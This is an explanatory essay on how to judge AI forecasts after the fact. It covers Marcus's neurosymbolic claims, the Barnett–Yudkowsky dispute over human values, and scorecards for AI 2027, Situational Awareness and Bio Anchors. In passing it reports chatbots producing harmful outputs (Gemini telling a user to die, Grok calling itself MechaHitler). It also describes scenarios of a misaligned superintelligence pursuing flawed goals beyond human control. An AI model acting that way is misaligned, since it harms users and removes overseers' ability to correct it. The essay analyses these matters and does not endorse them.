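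| Condition | Marcus on the Turing test, 2025 | Brockman on AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced beforehand | Yes, in 2014 | No, "spiritual concept" came with the launch |
| Reason independent of who won | Yes, he applied it to a much weaker chatbot | Doubtful, since a change to a contract doesn't change what a word means |
| Old result recorded plainly | Partly, "sort of" | No, "we're there" leaves the charter's definition unresolved |
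| Result that would settle it | Mostly, but with no pass mark | No, he left people to decide for themselves |

Marcus does well here, though not perfectly. Nobody has built his comprehension challenge, which he thinks would cost $25 million to $50 million, and its difficulty isn't fixed. In 2025 he wrote of models following an episode of *The Simpsons*, and then of models following four seasons of *Succession* and explaining in real time who was lying to whom. A model could plausibly manage one of these tasks years before the other. In 2022 he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films, which are also among the five tasks he set for 2029. But the promise covered only a model that was "just like GPT-3" and bigger. Developers have since added much more than size, so a model could do everything he described without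 obliging him to make the video.

Brockman could fix most of his column in two sentences by stating which definition he meant and whether Astra met the one in the charter. Marcus would need to choose a show, write the questions after it airs, and state the passing score.

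## When both sides say the outcome proved their theory

Turing's forecast was at least specific enough to check. Many arguments about AI concern a general view of how intelligence works or why AI might be dangerous, which somebody has defended for years in books, talks and blog posts. When something important happens, people on both sides say it proves them right. A view like this has no deadline to check, and often no single sentence to read strictly or charitably.

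A judge can still ask how strongly each side should have expected the outcome. An outcome supports one view over another only to the extent that the first view gave it a higher probability beforehand.

### How much credit an outcome can give

Suppose Ana and Ben have rival theories about AI. Ana's theory implied a 60% chance that a chatbot would pass a certain medical exam this year, and Ben's implied 50%. The chatbot passes, and Ana says this proves her theory, but the result supports it only slightly. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should raise the probability of Ana's from 50% to 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%.

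If Ben's theory had implied only a 10% chance, the ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, and the same neutral person should move to about 86%. Around ten separate results like the first one would have the same effect. Ana's forecast is 60% in both cases, so her credit depends on what Ben expected.

If the chatbot had failed the exam, the result would have counted against Ana's theory relative to Ben's, because she gave failure a 40% chance and Ben gave it 50% or 90%. A result can support a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it, so if Ana would have dismissed a failure, she shouldn't treat a pass as support.

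People rarely attach numbers to a general view, so a judge has to estimate them from what each side wrote before the outcome. This requires dating the texts and listing what each view ruled out or made unlikely. If reasonable readers could get both 1.2 and 6 from the same texts, the judge should say that the record is inconclusive. The judge also has to compare views that people actually held, because any view looks good next to a bad enough alternative.

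### Marcus and Claude Code

Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2001 that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic programs. A neural network learns from examples, by adjusting the connections between its units until it gives the right outputs. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes an old experiment that shows what he thinks is missing. He trained small networks to repeat whatever number he gave them in binary, but he used only even numbers in training. The networks then managed some new even numbers and got every odd number wrong, answering 14, for instance, when he gave them 15. (Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1.)

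A symbolic program applies explicit rules to symbols. The rule "output x" works for any x, so a one-line program would have passed Marcus's test. But somebody has to write the rules, and symbolic programs have done badly at tasks for which nobody knows how to write them, such as recognising a rabbit in a photo. A hybrid or "neurosymbolic" system combines symbolic techniques with neural networks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used neural networks to judge moves and positions, and a symbolic search to work through the moves that might follow.

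In March 2022, Marcus argued for hybrids in an article in the magazine *Nautilus* titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". (Deep learning means neural networks with many layers.) He also warned that researchers "may already be running into scaling limits", where scaling means building bigger networks and training them on more data.

Four years later, Marcus claimed that Anthropic's Claude Code had proved him right. Claude Code lets a large language model (LLM) read a programmer's files, edit them, run the result and try again if something breaks. In April 2026, after its source code leaked, Marcus reported in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that it had at its centre 3,167 lines of old-fashioned rules, largely one big if-then structure with 486 branch points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He called this a "massive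 vindication" of himself and of others who had stood by neurosymbolic AI.

Critics think Marcus replaced a bold claim with a weak one. Many people knew him for saying that language models were the wrong approach, but now he counted one as a win for his side if it ran inside an ordinary program or called a code interpreter or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof). He had made a similar argument in 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. A commenter in a Hacker News thread about that essay replied that if access to the programming language Python counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. A reader of the Claude Code post gave an earlier example, recalling that OpenAI had used simple text matching to flag GPT-3's unsafe answers.

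Marcus has a good reply to the charge that he changed his position. In the 2018 paper he wrote "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning" and called it "one tool among many". He also didn't stretch the word "hybrid" to fit Claude Code, since he had already counted AlphaGo, the protein-folding system AlphaFold2 and even Google Search as mixtures of the two techniques in the Nautilus essay.

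But if Google Search was a hybrid in 2022, then predicting that successful AI would be hybrid ruled out very little, because almost any product built on a neural network has some ordinary software around it.

In the 2018 paper, Marcus also made a more specific suggestion, which was to join deep learning, "which excels at perceptual classification", to symbolic systems, "which excel at inference and abstraction". Claude Code fits this suggestion less well, because the network works out what is wrong with a program and how to fix it, while the rules mostly manage the process. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad problems, fits it better, because a rule-based engine does much of the deduction.

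### What each side said about scaling

How much credit Marcus deserves also depends on what his opponents expected. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need", but it is hard to find a prominent opponent who made such a strong claim. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that language models got steadily better at predicting words with scale, and Marcus was right to point out that predicting words isn't the same as comprehension.

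Geoffrey Hinton came closer to ruling hybrids out. The Nautilus essay quotes him as saying that deep learning would "be able to do everything" and that putting more money into symbolic approaches was "a huge mistake". Yet Marcus's 2018 paper cites an interview in which Hinton said, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the field would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". People who reject symbols as a theory of how intelligence works can still expect a neural network to use a calculator, as people do.

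These are guesses at the probabilities each view implied in 2022, and readers can put in their own:

| Outcome | Marcus's view | Rival view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading coding tool wraps a language model in ordinary software | 0.95 | "Scale will drive most progress": 0.9 | about 1.1 |
| The same outcome | 0.95 | "Networks will need no symbolic software": 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Bigger networks soon reason much better | 0.3 | "Scale will drive most progress": 0.8 | about 0.4 |

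Claude Code therefore counts heavily against anyone who expected networks to work entirely alone, but hardly at all against people who expected most of the progress to come from scale. The last row counts against Marcus by about 2.7 to 1.

His warning about scaling was the riskier claim, and it has held up less well. GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and correctly answered every question on his earlier lists of GPT failures. In *How to Rethink A.I.*, a 2025 essay for The New York Times, Marcus conceded that "Scaling worked for a while" and wrote that it had started to falter over the previous year. By his own later account, the "already" of 2022 was about two years early. He had hedged it with "may", which makes the error smaller, but the essay's title had no hedge.

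He has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". The essay does argue this, and the question is still open. But it also said that some limits were already close, which his description leaves out. In July 2024 he went further, writing in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it wouldn't disappear completely. Less than two years later he praised a product containing a generative model as the biggest advance since the LLM.

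Counting Claude Code's if-then branches can't test his claim about why it is good, because the count doesn't show how much they contribute. A test would need to run the same model with simpler software, and older models with the same software, and compare the results. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup than with the other, so the surrounding software can matter a great deal, although the better setup just preserved more of the model's own reasoning. But the November 2025 turning point in coding came with new models, when Claude Code had been available for months.

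Marcus should have to say how much of the improvement in Claude Code came from the rules. He would have asked the same about scale if an enthusiast had cited the large neural network inside it as proof that scaling worked.

### Barnett, Yudkowsky and human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that a machine much smarter than people could be catastrophic if its goals didn't match human values. GPT-4, released in 2023, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when they phrased a request badly. Some people thought this showed that MIRI had overestimated how hard it would be to get AI to pursue what people intend, a problem known as alignment.

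The argument that followed was confusing because it involved three separate problems. An AI might not understand what people value. People might be unable to specify those values in a form a machine can use as a goal. Or the AI might understand those values but not adopt them as its goals.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4 should lead MIRI's researchers to think alignment somewhat easier than they did. Matthew Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. But he argues that an AI that merely understood them might lie or stay silent, whereas anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Engineers could in principle use those answers as the goal for another system. According to Barnett,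 MIRI used to say that specifying values in this way would be hard.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting values into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to fitting a perpetual motion machine with smoother ball bearings, which improves a part that was never the main obstacle.

### Checking the older texts

People argue most about Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Its hero owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells the device to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Each correction to the wish leaves another horrible way to satisfy it, and Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

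In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top saying that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that it was about how complicated human values are, and that its example didn't involve an AI. A judge shouldn't give the note much weight, because he wrote it after GPT-4 had come out. The original essay does fit the note fairly well, though. The Outcome Pump can't take instructions in English, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand them, and Yudkowsky wrote even then that a safe genie must share the wisher's values. But he spent most of the essay on how hard it is to say what you want, which is Barnett's subject.

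Later texts are more explicit. They include MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares on teaching machines what to value; Yudkowsky's answer in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015); a MIRI survey of research problems (Taylor et al., 2016); and two 2017 texts that Barnett quotes, MIRI's technical agenda and a talk by Soares.

| Text | Is specifying values hard? | Is making the AI care hard? |
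|---|---|---|
| MIRI's announcement, 2015 | Yes, a formal specification could fit human intentions poorly | Not addressed in the abstract |
| Yudkowsky in Edge, 2015 | Not addressed in the relevant passage | Yes, raw intelligence doesn't prevent bad goals |
| Taylor et al., 2016 | Yes, one of two major obstacles | Not directly; the other obstacle is avoiding harm when the objective is imperfect |
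| Soares's talk, 2017 | Yes, the objective can leave out things people care about | Yes, the AI has to be properly connected to its objective |
| MIRI's agenda, 2017 | Yes, writing intentions out in full is "implausible if not impossible" | Yes, working out the intended goals is "not sufficient" |

Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying values as a serious problem in its own right. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also calls a solution to the problem of learning values "vital". These passages are evidence against the claim that MIRI always thought the only hard part was getting an AI to care about those values. Soares has written that pointing an AI at anything at all is the "lion's share" of the problem, which implies that some of the problem lies elsewhere.

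Yudkowsky is right that none of these texts predicts a superintelligence that isn't smart enough to understand people. The 2017 agenda explicitly warns that understanding isn't enough.

Both sides can find real quotations that help them, sometimes in two versions of the same paper. Soares defended himself with a line from the abstract of his paper on learning values, that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". That line isn't in the abstract MIRI announced in January 2015, which instead contains a warning that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". The version Soares quoted appears to date from 2016. Both versions came out years before GPT-4, so neither was rewritten to suit the outcome.

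A reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read the old essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008. The 2024 reader probably also knows them better than the people who wrote them. The students who misremembered their own forecasts about Nixon did so within six months, and the essays are much older than that.

### What GPT-4 showed

Suppose an optimist in 2016 would have given a 60% chance that, before anybody built a superintelligence, a chatbot would judge everyday moral questions about as well as an average person and usually do what people meant. If Barnett reads the old texts correctly, MIRI's view might have implied a 10% chance of this outcome, and the ratio of the optimist's probability to MIRI's is 6. If Yudkowsky reads them correctly, MIRI's view might have implied a 50% chance, and the ratio is 1.2.

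The texts don't settle which figure is closer. The 2017 agenda compared human values to pictures of cats. Nobody can write a rule for recognising a cat, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and MIRI thought a system might learn values in a similar way. So MIRI did not rule out what GPT-4 did. But it also worried about a far more powerful machine that would search for any gap between its stated goal and what people wanted. An average person's moral judgement might not hold up under such a search. One objection to Barnett was that anybody can already get average human judgement by phoning a stranger, and that this hasn't made alignment easier. Others answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a system could consult a built-in model before every decision.

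Still, GPT-4's behaviour must be at least weak evidence against MIRI's view. In his 2017 talk, Soares called the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which follows its instructions literally and floods the room, a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. GPT-4 usually doesn't behave like the broom, and if it had, it is hard to believe that nobody at MIRI would have cited it as support.

Soares could reply that his broom was running a program with an explicit objective, and that language models don't work that way. Tetlock's experts often used the same defence, that the condition for their prediction was never met. It is partly fair here, because the objective was in the original story. But using it means admitting that MIRI had a poor idea of how people would build AI.

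MIRI's clearest miss was about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised somebody's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Machines now understand English sentences very well but don't control Earth's destiny. Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to get so good at language so early. That error should count against them, but it is better evidence about their forecasts of AI's abilities than about whether a powerful AI would care.

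A year after the post, Barnett stood by the argument but regretted the careless wording. He restated it more simply, saying that around 2015 many people worried about AI safety had expected an AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, and that language models usually don't. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain instead, as the title indicates, that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky's view. If that is so, GPT-4 can't have counted against it. The two complaints are consistent only if Yudkowsky's view changed in between, and he denies that it did.

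Both sides have offered predictions that could help settle the dispute. In 2023 Barnett offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what a superintelligent machine should do, wouldn't invent the sort of indirect proposals that alignment researchers have made since then. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the dispute. Both predictions could easily come true, and then each side could cite a success without the dispute being any closer to settled.

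## Grading a long forecast made of many claims

Barnett and Soares each offered a single prediction to help settle their dispute. Some forecasters describe an entire future, with dozens of claims about what will happen and when. A judge can start grading such a forecast years before its final deadline, but has to choose which claims to count and how much weight to give each one. Two honest judges can choose differently and reach very different scores.

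### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues, tells a story of how AI might go from unreliable assistants to a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Alexander is the blogger who retried Marcus's prompts on GPT-3. The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and gives many figures for specific dates, including benchmark scores, revenue and computing power.

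Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, graded the claims about 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The project is their own research group, so they were grading their own work, but they published the individual results in a spreadsheet.

The grading of AI 2027's numerical predictions used a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. The published grading gave 0.44 for valuation. The difference is probably due to exact dates, since the scenario came out on 3 April and the end of June was nearly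 three months away.

With waits this short, the multiplier can depend heavily on the date of the grading. A company's valuation can stay the same for months and then jump when it raises money. A few months after the grading, Lifland thought valuations were roughly in line with the scenario again.

The same delay can also sound trivial or serious depending on whether people express it in months or as a slower pace of progress. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, noted that on 3 October an AI system beat the score that AI 2027 had projected for August on a test of using a computer. That is one or two months late. But August was only four or five months after the scenario's publication, so progress on this test ran at between 0.67 and 0.83 times the projected pace. At the lower pace, events that AI 2027 put in January 2027 would happen near the end of that year.

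### Fifteen predictions, several averages

The headline estimate was that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That estimate came from sorting 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaging across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference arises because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. In an invented example, the seven computing predictions run at 90% of the expected pace, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, run at 60%. The average over all 15 predictions is then 74%, but the average over the five categories is 66%.

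The choice matters because the authors use the multiplier to forecast. In AI 2027, the "takeoff" from full automation of coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027. The table stretches that year by simple division, counting from April 2025:

| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest | 58% | April 2028 | early 2030 |
| Categories, highest | 66% | end of 2027 | mid-2029 |
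| Single predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | end of 2028 |
| Single predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

(The authors then pushed their own dates back further, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.)

They preferred the categories because they were mostly unsure what a given amount of computing power would achieve, not how much of it companies would buy. That is a good reason. Seven predictions about one construction boom also tend to succeed or fail together, so they are worth less than seven independent ones. A suspicious reader could point out that the authors explained this weighting only when they published the results. But it made their scenario look worse, which is not what people usually do when they cheat. (It also brought the answer closer to what both men believed by then, since their own forecasts had moved later during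 2025.)

### The graph with an error

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a task takes a skilled person. This "time horizon" had grown at 1.04 times the pace that the authors say their April 2025 model implied. The graph they originally shared showed a faster pace because of an error, and actual growth was 0.66 times that pace.

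So AI was either slightly ahead of the prediction or a third behind it. The measure is an important one. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) call the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

The graph was the prediction, because readers saw it and could act on it. The other path is still useful for judging how well the forecasters understood the subject, as long as somebody else can run the April 2025 version of the model and get the same result. If a sceptic had published a graph on which AI improved too slowly, and explained after AI overtook it that the curve contained a mistake, people would reasonably ask to see the working. The 1.04 figure also depends on the forecasters' choice to compare reality with a typical path among those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Their model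 also produced many slower paths.

A fair record would give 0.66 for the published forecast and mention the 1.04 beside it.

### Claims that were easy or already true

The authors also went through the story passage by passage and found most of its descriptions on pace. They had expected companies to advertise AI agents that could order a burrito, and expected those agents to struggle to find many users. In July 2025 OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people adopted the agent. The authors also recorded misses. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind it, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

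Other passages explained how a company trains a model to follow a written list of rules. The authors wrote that this "was already true at the time we published" and called it an easy prediction.

Easy claims can greatly inflate a forecast's score. If 12 of a scenario's 20 claims were already true when it came out, and 4 of the other 8 came true later, its author can advertise a score of 16 out of 20, or 80%, although the score on the claims that were in doubt is only 50%. A grader should exclude the 12 claims that were already true. For the rest, it helps to ask what someone who disagreed with the author would have expected, as with Ana's and Ben's theories about the medical exam.

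Vague claims cause trouble here, as they did in Marcus's tweet. AI 2027 predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and its authors thought this had happened. One reader had imagined a model that learned from the news every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

The scenario also predicted that AI in real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The authors listed this as a possible counterexample and pointed to a footnote that limited the claim to behaviour users hadn't prompted. That exception counts because they published it in advance, but users had prompted only some of Grok's behaviour, so half a point seems fair.

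### An outside count

By April 2026 an outsider with no connection to the authors had divided AI 2027 into 53 predictions and was tracking them all. Of these, 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The headline was that 27 of the 53 were confirmed, ahead or on track. The same labels support several other headlines:

| What the grader counts | Result |
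|---|---|
| Confirmed, out of all 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track, out of all 53 | 51% |
| The same, leaving out the 9 not yet testable | 61% |
| The same, also leaving out the 13 "emerging" | 87% |

Any of these figures is honest if the grader says which one it is. The 26% is a poor summary in April 2026 because it counts claims about 2027 as failures. The 87% is too favorable because the claims graded "emerging" may include some that are going badly.

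The 51% and the 65% from February measure different things, although the tracker's author thought they were broadly in line. If every event in a scenario took one and a half times as long as predicted, events would unfold at 67% of the predicted pace, but none would meet its deadline.

The totals also don't show the tracker's most interesting finding, that dangers tended to arrive earlier than predicted and abilities later. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, about a year before a fictional model in AI 2027 was supposed to do something similar. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%.

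### The 17% figure

The February grading gave its lowest mark, 17% of the predicted pace, to "uplift", its term for how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. One blogger argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, and that the 65% came mostly from less relevant measures such as benchmark scores and data centres.

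Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the number was misleading. After they published AI 2027, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The authors therefore lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.6 times by the end of the year. They now believe the true figures were 1.0 and 1.3. AI's contribution grew by 0.3, as predicted, but it ended the year at the level they had originally estimated for April. A grader who compares the year-end figure with the original forecast therefore finds no progress.

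The blogger accepted the explanation and corrected the post, which had described uplift itself as 17% of the prediction. Lifland's reply was also confusing because it called the pace "17% slower", which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. In a separate comment, AI Futures Project said the method arguably grades the forecast too harshly.

The authors are right about the rate, and the blogger was right that the level matters. If AI was helping researchers less than the authors believed, full automation was further away than they thought. It is clearest to say that uplift grew at about the expected rate but was most of a year behind the forecast. Calling this a pace of 17% implies that everything will take six times as long, which nobody in the argument believed.

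All of this rests on weak measurements, because uplift is hard to observe and much of the evidence comes from asking people how much faster they feel. One reader of the grading noted that estimates from users of a single Anthropic model ranged from 30% to 700%. The same reader cited the programmers in METR's experiment as a reason to distrust such reports.

### Two more verdicts in 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. AI had probably sped up since February, but the update also dropped older predictions from the list, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been a bad miss, and those about computing power in late 2025.

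Dropping old predictions makes sense for tracking where AI stands now, but less sense for judging the scenario, because a missed prediction for 2025 is still a miss in 2026. It would be cleanest to publish two scores, one for the original list and one for the current list. Without both, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in the score came from real events and how much from changes to the list.

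Their biggest error by then was about how prominent AI would be to the public. A survey they had chosen as the measure showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may well be right, and their complaint is easier to accept because they left the bad result in the table. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records another wrong prediction, the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects.

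Todd (2026) cites the 70–90% figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concludes that AI 2027 was one of the most accurate forecasts. He points out that it was too cautious on revenue. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd also mentions that AI 2027 was a modal forecast, which follows the most likely course of events, rather than a median forecast, which gives the date by which an event has an even chance of happening. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so events could run later than the scenario without contradicting what he believed.

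Events are also likely to fall behind a story of this kind for a mathematical reason. Suppose the story has ten steps. Each most often takes one month, but some drag on, so the average is two months. A writer who always chooses the most likely duration finishes the story in 10 months, while the real events take 20 on average. Events would move at 50% of the predicted pace, even though the writer had judged every step correctly.

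The next assessment instead found reality ahead of the forecast on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Three months earlier, such a speed-up had a less than 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model. The 2025 scenario was therefore more accurate on this point than their later model.

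The five months could easily disappear. As Lorica notes, METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 17% score in February came from a different measure, which covered only the software side of research, so the two results don't show a jump from far behind to well ahead.

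### Scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the American government would eventually launch its own AGI project. Graders have disagreed more about which part of the essay to test than about the facts.

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle audited the arithmetic in Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and better algorithms each to contribute roughly a factor of three a year, or about a factor of ten together. Delisle found this roughly supported, although individual models could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Jamie Harris covered the essay's full range of claims in March 2026.

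A third scorecard, written two years after the essay, covered eight claims. Three were on track (AI's ability at office work, the growth in computing power and algorithms, and the surge in investment), one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The share on track was therefore three out of eight, or three out of four if only the claims judged on track or wrong are counted.

The wrong claim was that open-source AI would fade because the leading companies would keep their methods secret. By mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone could download were three to six months behind the best private ones. A defender can correctly say that the very best models are still private, but the grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice to guard AI models like state secrets depends on it. When a reader objected that this was a miss but not a clear one, the grader agreed that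 "open models will fade" and "secrecy gives a lasting advantage" were separate claims, and that only the first had clearly failed. It would have been better to grade them in separate rows.

The scores also depended on when the grading was done. The third scorecard gave Aschenbrenner no credit on revenue because he had sketched a rate of about $100 billion a year, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July.

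An overall score for the essay would mislead at least some readers, because they rely on different claims. An investor deciding whether to build data centres would care most about Delisle's audit, in which the essay does well. A government deciding how tightly to guard AI models needs to know how the essay did on open-source AI, its weakest point.

### Which part of Bio Anchors failed?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model known as Bio Anchors to calculate when somebody would be able to afford to train an AI that could transform the world. She estimated how much computation the training would take, using comparisons with biology such as the human brain. She combined this with estimates of how much people would spend, how cheap computing would become, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required, and arrived at a date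 around the 2050s.

Nobody can prove Cotra's date wrong for another quarter of a century, but judges can already check the inputs behind it. Alexander did so in a retrospective that a reader quotes beneath the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

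Over five years, improving by 30% a year multiplies what a given computer can do by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. Improving by 200% a year means tripling it each year, which multiplies it by 3⁵, or 243. So after five years the model's estimate of this factor was already about 65 times too low, and getting the other inputs right could not make up for it.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, about a fairly easy image-recognition task on which the simple improvements had already been made. She had said she was least sure of this input. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned that the complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Alexander calls that criticism "spiritually correct". But nostalgebraist had mainly criticized the estimate for the price of computing, which held up, and had used algorithms only as a secondary example, so nostalgebraist deserves credit for the general warning but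 not for finding the fault.

Another reader suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithms, some other input would have shifted to keep the date respectable. The reader meant the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not lying. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra later moved to earlier dates, as opinion around her did, and said that this came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from new events.

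Alexander answered that only one study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, which left little room to adjust the figure. The reader replied that Cotra's later update changed about five other things, so there had been plenty of room to adjust elsewhere. Rerunning the 2020 model with only the algorithm figure corrected would show whether that figure alone can explain the late date, but neither the rerun nor the published texts can show whether Cotra would have believed the result in 2020.

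Cotra's current view is very different from her earlier forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This new forecast doesn't make the earlier one any more accurate.

### Right about most things and wrong about the main one

One bad input could ruin the answer in Bio Anchors because the model multiplied its inputs together. AI 2027 has a similar weakness, but it is harder to see because the forecast is written as a story. Until early 2027, the forecast mostly continues trends visible in 2025. After that, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. As one critic put it, these are two stories, and the first doesn't imply the second.

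Someone who expects AI to improve steadily and never explode could have agreed with most of the first story, so even a long list of accurate details is only very weak evidence for the explosive view over the gradual one. If a grader reports that 80% of the claims came true, readers may think the ending is 80% likely, even though the claims about adverts and revenue have almost no bearing on it.

METR's finding is more relevant, because fewer people with the gradual view expected it. After reading it, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of an AI able to replace human AI researchers arriving in 2027 at a little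 under 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. Many people who forecast later dates accept that it will. They doubt that an AI superhuman at AI research will quickly become superhuman at everything else, since it might need data from other fields that takes years to collect. The two sides disagree about that step, and METR has no evidence on it.

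AI 2027 could also turn out wrong about China, company valuations and the size of OpenBrain's lead, but right that AI research runs out of human control in 2027. Its average score would then matter little. For now, a judge can say that events in the first half of the story have come somewhat later than predicted on most measures and earlier on a few, name the claims behind that verdict, and leave the second half ungraded until its dates arrive.

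## Scoring a person's or a group's whole record

*AI 2027* is a single forecast from a small group. Even its final grade will be weak evidence of how well its authors predict things in general, since they may just have been lucky or unlucky. A track record, meaning the graded results of all of someone's predictions in a defined set, gives luck more chances to even out. But people can easily disagree about which predictions to include and how to grade them, and one famous record has been scored at both 86% and 7% on the same predictions.

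### Choosing the claims first

A judge should decide which predictions to include before looking up any results. That means naming the sources and the dates they cover, defining what counts as a prediction, and deciding how to treat repeats and claims that nobody can resolve. For example, a judge could score every dated forecast in someone's newsletter from 2023 to 2025, rather than only her five worst forecasts, which would make anybody look bad.

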